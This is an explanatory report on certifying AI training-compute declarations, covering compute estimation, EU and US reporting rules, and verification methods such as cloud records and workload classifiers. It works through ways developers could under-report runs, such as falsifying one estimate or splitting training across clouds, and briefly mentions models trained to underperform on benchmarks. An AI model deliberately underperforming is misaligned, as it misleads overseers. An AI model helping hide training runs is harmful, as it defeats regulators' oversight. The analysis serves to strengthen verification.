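# Multi-Stakeholder Certification of AI Compute and Training-Run Reports: Can It Work?

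## What the regime would certify and who takes part

Multi-stakeholder certification of AI compute is a proposed way to check how AI developers use computing power and whether they report their large training runs truthfully. Companies, governments and civil-society organisations (non-profits independent of both, such as human-rights or consumer groups) would run the scheme together. No complete scheme of this kind seems to exist, but several of its parts do. Other industries have long run comparable schemes, such as the Kimberley Process for rough diamonds.

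"Compute" means both the computing work that AI chips do and their capacity to do it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single elementary calculation such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Developers train a model by having chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is that process from start to finish, and for the most capable models it occupies thousands of chips or more for months. The total compute a run uses depends mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of times the training passes over that data (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

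Running a single copy of a trained model takes comparatively little compute. Copies can also leak or be stolen, and then nobody can tell which computers are running them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI are not enough and that some oversight has to begin earlier, while the developer still needs many chips in one system.

### Why compute

Chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost once somebody has published or stolen them. A large run needs a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which outsiders can often find. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties (detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain), and rate no other input to AI as high on all four.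 These ratings are their own judgement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, adds necessity to the list because the compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Concentration is the best documented of these properties. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the lithography machines required for the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports these facts and includes a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

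This is a better argument for overseeing chips than for overseeing training runs. Knowing that a company owns 100,000 chips of a certain speed gives a ceiling on what it could have trained, but doesn't show what it did train, since the same chips are also used to serve customers, run small experiments or sit idle. Sastry and colleagues distinguish hardware capacity from the compute used to train a particular model, and note that there is no complete standard for measuring the latter. Most of the difficulty in a certification scheme is in working out how much of a company's capacity went into a given model.

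Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms can achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and a small specialised model can be harmful in its own field. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think it is probably unworkable to keep any fixed amount of compute out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI systems, so that others have time to prepare before the same abilities spread.

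### One run, from declaration to certificate

Suppose a developer owns 80,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them for one 100-day training run. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that the scheme requires its members to declare any run above a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The developer first reports the training run's dates, number of chips and total compute. At this stage, the public has only the company's word. A verifier, an outside organisation with the right to inspect, then compares the report with other evidence, such as job logs, power records and the files the run produced. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification generally as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, the Board adds that verification must not compromise the system's security or the developer's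 proprietary information, which rules out giving the verifier everything. A certification scheme must still decide who should verify the reports and how sure the verifier must be, because the definition specifies neither.

The next step is certification, in which the scheme compares the verifier's findings with its written standard and issues a formal statement if they match. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Certification Working Group, 2024), by academic, industry and non-profit experts, describes certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet objective requirements, usually with a mark or label. A certificate is therefore only as informative as the standard behind it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common ways such programmes fail. Members may display the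 symbol without following the practices it stands for, or they may follow them and the programme may still miss its goal.

In accreditation, a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada examines the organisations that do the checking and decides whether they are fit to do it. It can also withdraw its approval. In the example, accreditation would cover the verifier's competence and independence but would add no evidence about the 50,000 chips.

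Suppose the verifier confirms the figure of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer receives its certificate. The developer had another 30,000 chips, which could have performed about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP over the same 100 days, enough for a second run just over the threshold. Even a correct certificate for the first run would not rule out the second.

### Four claims a certificate could make

The narrowest claim is that training a model took a stated amount of compute. The run itself produces evidence for this, such as saved intermediate versions of the model and logs, which a verifier can test by repeating parts of the computation. The developer wants to prove that something did happen, so it has strong reason to keep good records. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier checking only a narrow claim can skip much of the work that a broad one requires.

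A claim of completeness, that no other large run took place, is much harder to verify because it is a negative statement about the whole company. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier must account for the use of every known data centre and rule out undeclared data centres or large collections of chips. A rational cheat will exploit the weakest point in these checks, so the verifier's chance of catching a cheat is roughly its chance at that point. Epoch AI's figures give a sense of how much room there is for a hidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and the imagined run needed 50,000.

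The third possible claim, about allocation, is that the company divided its compute among uses as stated. In the example, the developer had 192 million chip-hours over the 100 days and spent 120 million on the declared run. It might state that the other 72 million went to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could support such a statement. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its user and, depending on the kind of job, the model and data involved. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor checks the shares. In the paper's illustration, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the rest falls into smaller categories.

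An allocation claim can be wrong in two ways even if nobody falsifies the logs. First, the company may put compute in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of research that improves capabilities, and they list misclassification among the evasions that don't require an outright lie. Second, the company's total may be wrong, which would make every percentage in the disclosure wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that the auditor must confirm that the visible compute is divided as stated and that no other compute is hidden. An allocation claim about a whole company therefore depends on a claim that all its compute has been counted.

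Finally, the regime might certify only that the developer follows a reporting procedure, with a rule for deciding which runs to declare, a person responsible for the figures, and records that an auditor can read. Certifiers can establish this from documents and interviews, as they routinely do in other fields. But a company can follow its procedure and still get a total wrong, and a dishonest one can keep a run outside the procedure. The Certification Working Group warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. The same confusion is likely here, because the labels "certified reporting procedure" and "certified report" look nearly alike.

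None of the four claims covers whether a model is safe. Baker and colleagues make the general point that even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that training a model took fewer than some number of operations, someone must still show separately that the number is related to the risk.

### Who takes part, and what they want

Developers hold nearly all the evidence, including the logs, the code, the models and the staff who know what happened. They want others to believe them, but they don't want to show rivals how to copy their work. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, published a review of the pace of work at the AI developer Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic redacted a good deal of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material commercially sensitive and a possible roadmap for others, and accepted that the redactions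 make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Developers may also want the rules to bind their competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 30 November that voluntary measures are insufficient and that government agencies or licensed independent organisations should test models under federal law, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

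Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, hold a second set of records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how they already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run and the cloud company verifies the notice before granting access, much as airlines check passenger lists and banks check identities. The cloud companies' records are valuable because they do not come from the developer. That advantage disappears when a developer owns its data centres and shrinks when the cloud company would be reporting on one of its largest customers. Chip makers can report how many chips they sold and to whom. They want to keep selling, and Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks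 on use might open markets that export controls now close to them.

Only governments can compel a company to answer and punish it for lying. The Certification Working Group also wants governments to set the objectives, because it believes standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide what society should demand of AI. But governments want to know what foreign developers are doing and would rather not expose strategic projects at home. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states, judging whether each state's oversight meets an international standard, and leave individual firms to the states.

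Verifiers bring technical skill and, ideally, independence from the company they inspect. They need access and income. The Certification Working Group found that certifiers and their clients invest only when they expect enough demand to earn a return. In this field, that demand would probably have to come from a legal requirement or a large buyer that insists on certificates. There is disagreement over who should select and pay verifiers. One proposal, in California's bill SB 813, was for private certifiers to act under state authority.

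Civil-society organisations have no chips, few records and no power to compel anyone. They can offer independence from both the industry and the state, some knowledge of the people AI affects, and a reputation that makes a certificate more believable. In return they want published information and a say in what the standard covers. The exchange is uneven because they lend their names at the start, while the evidence behind the certificate may stay confidential between the developer and the verifier.

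### What exists in December 2026

Some US states have laws on AI reporting, but no known body accredits verifiers of compute or certifies reports of training runs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) describes California's SB 53, under which large developers disclose how they manage risk, and notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Ansari found that, as of April, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures supplied by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. Some developers volunteer more. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026), and it promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that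 outside evaluators will monitor such numbers. Audited reports of how developers allocate compute remain a proposal. Six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for external auditors, but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that it is voluntary, names no auditors and sets up no government certification. OpenAI has since engaged four assessors, but their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards, not how much compute a run used (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has tested in the laboratory a sensor that detects undeclared training from a chip's electric current. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have specified but not yet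 built a device to record all the data that enters or leaves a data centre.

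## Counting and declaring training compute

A certificate for a training run depends on one figure, the number of operations the run used. No meter records this number, so the developer estimates it from either the chips it ran or the model it built. The two estimates rarely match exactly. Regulators then have to decide which operations count and when the developer must report them.

### Two estimates of the same run

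The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, L the length of the run in seconds, and U the utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%.

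The other estimate needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about 6. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so P should count only those.

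Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both formulas. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card lists about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. That is 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 78 days on the 16,384 chips Meta used. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, and at 40% the total is about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

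The hardware figure is about 16% higher. Part of the gap comes from the short formula, which leaves out work that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues included that work and got 4.06 × 10^25. Utilisation could account for much of the rest, since the hardware figure would be 4.2 × 10^25 at 38% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^25 at 43%. The chip-hours may also cover restarts and later stages of training.

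Other models show wider gaps. Across 23 models with enough public data for both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose requiring developers to submit both estimates, which would also help a verifier spot false reports. The official total would be the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), although the paper's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. For Llama, both means come to 4.1 × 10^25.

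With the hardware method, a developer can double or halve its total by using the wrong peak speed for H, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The method also cannot show what the operations were for, and current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation when two share a chip. The model formula can assign operations to a particular training technique, but a verifier then needs the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers guard more closely than their chip counts. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer the hardware method when a regulator wants only a total for the whole run, and the model formula when the rules treat some techniques differently.

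### What belongs in the total

A recital of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, states that cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

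The choice makes a large difference for synthetic data, which one AI model generates to train another. Suppose the generating model is as large as the model in training, and the developer keeps one sample in ten. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the developer uses about 20 for each token it keeps. Training on that token once takes another 6. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count discarded samples too, so the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token kept. The narrower test excludes the compute used to generate reusable data like this, so the total is 6. If the developer kept only one sample in a hundred, the totals would be 206 and 6.

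Erben and colleagues defend their exclusion on practical grounds. An auditor often can't tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic, which model wrote them or how many samples the developer threw away. The Commission's exemption is narrower and covers only synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its declared total by publishing its synthetic data. Few companies would give away valuable data for that reason alone, but a certification standard would need to specify whether data published after the run qualifies.

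Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem inside the training run. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Most of the compute can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Both definitions count the search because it directly helped improve the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the developer may leave out the compute used to train a separate grading model.

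In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A company might use 10^27 FLOP to train the large model and 5 × 10^24 to train the small one. The European Commission does not ask the company to add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. Neither do Erben and colleagues, who see no reliable way to work out how much of the small model's ability came from the large one. The small model could therefore stay below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP while having abilities that normally take far more compute.

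The large model may need its own declaration, but this is less clear if the company uses it only internally, because the EU duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites legal work by Pistillo concluding that the Act covers AI systems in internal use, with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that much of the practical detail is still missing.

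The two definitions also give different totals for models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into a mixture of experts. Under the guidelines, the developer adds up the compute used to train all the combined weights, which comes to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models does not add their abilities together. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence that any had.

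A model under continuous training has no obvious final compute total. The European Commission starts the count at the beginning of the large pre-training run and treats everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross 10^25 FLOP during an update a year later, so its developer has to keep tracking the total. A certificate for such a model needs a date, because later updates can add to the total.

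Both definitions leave out failed experiments and exploratory research, and the Commission also excludes safety tests. An honest company's declared totals will therefore add up to less than the compute it used. Anyone trying to account for all of its chips has to count the excluded work separately.

### The EU duty to notify

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can change the threshold without new legislation.

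Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice contains the estimated total to two significant figures and a description of the method. A developer may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this and can't rely on its own safety measures to do so. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Article 53 covers nearly all general-purpose models, including smaller ones. Their developers must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy use, and must show it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

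The European Commission lets developers choose either formula, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin covers every estimate for Llama above. But a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and so does not notify, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the legal threshold. A certification scheme could reduce this problem by asking for declarations from about 7 × 10^24 upward, since a 30% error in an estimate below that would not reach the threshold.

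The law leaves open when a developer "knows" that a run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues set out six possible moments for the notice:

| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design, approximate parameters and data, preliminary training plan |
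| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and more reliable compute estimates |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside for the run |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically after 2–6 months | The final total |

They choose resource commitment as the point for giving notice. Before then, the plan may still change, and a notice could describe a run that never happens. Once training has started, the developer has begun spending the money and a regulator can no longer act beforehand. At commitment, the developer has a firm estimate and has not yet used most of the compute.

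The choice is sensible, but it gives less warning than it seems to. If a company commits its chips five days before the start and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the notice arrives on the ninth day of training. The study is also inconsistent about the timing, since elsewhere it puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before the run. A regulator also cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so Erben and colleagues suggest further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

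They would also ask for more in the first notice than the Commission does, including the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the basic design of the model. An outsider could use these details to redo the calculation, which may not be possible with only a total and a description of the method.

Until August 2026 the European Commission could not punish a developer that failed to notify. Since 2 August it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical talks. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change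 these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of evidence about a training run that a company didn't report. But the office's capacity is in doubt. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

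### What American rules ask for

The United States came closest to a system of declared runs under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told companies to report continuously on planned and ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations, how they protected those models, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 101,000 H100s. A developer with 80,000 H100s could have carried out a run of 10^26 operations in a few months without reaching the cluster threshold. The order also called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines.

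President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, but to determine which developers the law covers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must disclose how they manage risk, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. None of these duties requires a developer to state how much compute a run used.

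The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 is similar. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, raises the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators had passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. That clause could cover small models distilled from expensive ones, which a simple compute threshold misses.

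| Rule | Threshold | What developers report about compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Estimated total and method, within two weeks | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No total | In force from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No total | Starts in January 2027 |
| US order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Planned and current training; size and location of clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

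Llama 3.1 405B was trained with roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, about four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. For a certification scheme, the difference in what developers must report matters more than the difference in thresholds. In Europe, developers must report a figure, which a verifier can check. In California and New York, a developer that wrongly estimates its run at 9 × 10^25 concludes that the law doesn't apply to that model and files nothing about it, so a certification scheme there would first have to get developers to declare their compute.

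### Does training compute still track capability?

Compute thresholds became popular because larger training runs tended to produce better models. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute is less closely related to the abilities that worry regulators. It predicts average scores across many tasks fairly weakly, and performance on any single task poorly.

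Ansari argues that the link between training compute and capability no longer holds at the frontier. A model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, which uses compute after training. Software around the model can give it tools and a memory. Developers can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that uses more compute at run time. The figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size would put the second model well below every threshold in the table.

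In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, post-training (the stages that follow the main run) worth about 2% of the original compute raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%. Models had earlier needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. These gains were on one narrow benchmark, and small models still lacked the flexibility of large ones. Post-training's share of compute has also grown, from about 1% for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B to roughly 20% in total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025.

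This growth weakens the case for one of the study's own proposals. To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because it is about the size of the measurement error. But reasoning training on the scale of R1's would be right at the limit, and developers could skip detailed records of slightly smaller efforts despite their large effect on what the model can do.

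Defenders of thresholds answer that the figure only has to pick out models for closer examination. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, which requires only a rough ranking, not a fixed link between compute and danger. Companies have tended to put savings from better algorithms into larger runs, so the leading models have remained near the top of the ranking. The Commission can designate a dangerous small model individually. The alternatives also have faults. A benchmark can't be run until the model exists, and a developer can train a model to underperform on it. A threshold based on cost would need constant correction because computing gets cheaper every year. Ansari accepts much of this and regards training compute as a useful first filter that is not enough on its own.

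I find the filter argument persuasive for pre-training and much weaker for compute at run time.

Erben and colleagues leave run-time compute out of their thresholds, arguing that companies further down the chain decide how to use it. But the leading developers mostly serve their own models and make many of those decisions themselves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling (2025)* proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. If the weights were equal, a developer that cut training compute tenfold and raised run-time compute tenfold would keep the same score. Run-time compute varies from one use to the next, and nobody knows it when the developer commits its chips to a run, so the measure suits a later report better than an early notice.

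Where to set the threshold is also disputed. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs exceed a fixed limit tenfold about 18 months after first reaching it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could focus on the newest models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range for planning an inspectorate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were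 about to cross the existing threshold.

A higher threshold would save work, but it would also exempt from notification more of the small, heavily post-trained models that critics worry about. Some proposals for international agreements are stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which specify a limit above which training would be banned, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, to restrict how much developers could improve existing models.

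A certification scheme can start before this dispute is settled. It could ask developers to list separately the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data, and to name any larger model they distilled from. A verifier could then use the same declaration to calculate the total under the Commission's definition or a narrower one, and regulators could see which part of the compute was growing.

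## Checking a declared training run

A declaration gives the verifier a compute total, some dates and perhaps a description of the model. The verifier can compare the total with other figures, check with the company that rented out the chips, study how the chips behaved, repeat parts of the training, or rely on signed records and mathematical proofs. The table lists these methods in order of how much access to the developer's systems they require.

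| Method | What the developer supplies | What a passed check establishes | What the verifier learns | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Two or more totals and the figures behind them | The figures fit together | Model size, amount of data, number of chips | Usable now |
| Cloud records | Consent for the cloud company to share them | A ceiling on the compute used | Size and timing of large jobs | Usable now for rented chips |
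| Workload classifiers | A description of each large job | A job was probably training, or probably was not | Patterns of power, network and chip use | Tested only with cooperative users |
| Re-running segments | Saved states of the model, code and data | Sampled parts of the run happened as declared | Nearly everything, without special precautions | Prototypes for small models |
| Hardware attestation | Statements signed by its chips | A particular program ran on a particular chip | Little beyond the agreed facts | On sale, but unsuited to the largest runs |
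| Cryptographic proof | A mathematical proof of the computation | The computation followed the stated rules | Almost nothing else | Works for a model's replies, not for large training runs |

Cryptographic proof comes last although it exposes the least, because the developer would have to build it into the software that runs the training.

### Comparing independent estimates

The easiest check requires only documents. The verifier compares the developer's hardware-based estimate of training compute with its model-based estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is weak evidence of non-compliance. The EU's AI Office could start making these comparisons now because it can already demand the figures.

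The tenfold limit leaves a lot of room for under-reporting near a threshold. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold, and submits an honest hardware estimate and a false model estimate of 3.3 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by a factor of about nine, so the declaration passes. Their geometric mean, which Erben and colleagues propose as the official total, is just under the 10^25 threshold. A developer could therefore hide a run of up to 3.2 times the threshold (the square root of ten) by falsifying one estimate. With the harmonic mean from the study's annex, the figure rises to 5.5 times.

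A twofold limit would reduce these figures to 1.4 and 1.5, but it would also flag some honest developers, because the gap varied widely across the study's 23 models. A simpler fix is to examine every run where either estimate exceeds the threshold.

Neither repair works against a developer that lowers both estimates by the same factor, because the two then agree. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot detect this kind of fraud. The developer supplies all the figures, and a regulator or trusted third party would need access to the hardware to check them directly.

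The verifier can make the lie harder to sustain by making its own estimates. For example, it could estimate chip-hours from the electricity the training used. This helps most when the electricity figures come from a utility and cover periods short enough to isolate the run. The verifier could also roughly estimate the compute from the finished model's test results. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. But a small model distilled from a large one would look suspicious even if its developer had been honest.

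### The cloud company's records

The cloud company's logs give the verifier a source of information other than the developer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that customers have little ability to alter the billing records. They interviewed six cloud companies, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and found that cloud companies often also record how heavily each machine's chips and memory are used. Cloud companies do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

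Billing records set an upper limit on the size of a run. If the developer with 80,000 chips had rented all of them for 100 days, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP is below this limit, but so is any smaller figure. The limit can therefore expose overreporting but not underreporting, which is the main concern for a certification scheme.

To find under-reporting, the verifier has to link particular chips to a particular job. Traffic between machines helps, because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data. If 50,000 chips on one fast network exchanged data steadily for 100 days and sent little data outside it or received little from outside, they were very probably training a single model. A declaration of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^26, would leave almost half of the chips' capacity unexplained. The developer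 would have to explain the gap, which might have a legitimate cause such as repeated hardware failures.

Processors contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and these counts can narrow the range further. Power readings are a weaker substitute because power use does not rise in proportion to useful work. Heim and colleagues point out that even good measurements give only an upper limit on the run's compute, since some of the operations may not have contributed to it.

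These records lose most of their value when the developer runs its own data centres, as several leading developers do. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of its chips. That would prevent a company from avoiding the rules by acting as its own customer, but it would not make the records independent. For these developers, a scheme needs figures from an outside party, such as the electricity supplier or the chip maker.

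A developer can also spread its training over several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. They would then notice a customer computing fast enough to reach the threshold within a few months, even if it moved to another company before reaching it.

Getting access to the records is more a legal problem than a technical one. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need either cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. A certification scheme is well suited to this arrangement because it can make consent a condition of membership, whichever country a developer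 is in.

### Workload classifiers

A classifier is a program that estimates what kind of job a group of chips was running from their power use, network traffic and activity. Large training runs are recognisable because they keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. A verifier could use a classifier to test a developer's statement that some of its chips were serving customers while the rest were training.

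The best-known result comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains machine-level records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Researchers trained classifiers on these records and reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, while Ansari cites the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training. The difference matters because a compute verifier mainly needs to distinguish training a model from running it, and a classifier that can tell models apart may still confuse the two. Other classifiers have reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, some using only power draw.

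Heim and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than in real use. They worked with few types and sizes of machine. And an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The last problem gets worse when the jobs of interest are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, and ten of them are training runs that customers should declare. A classifier that mislabels 5% of each kind of job would flag nine or ten of those training runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. A classifier is therefore a reasonable way to choose which jobs to examine, but a poor basis for refusing a certificate.

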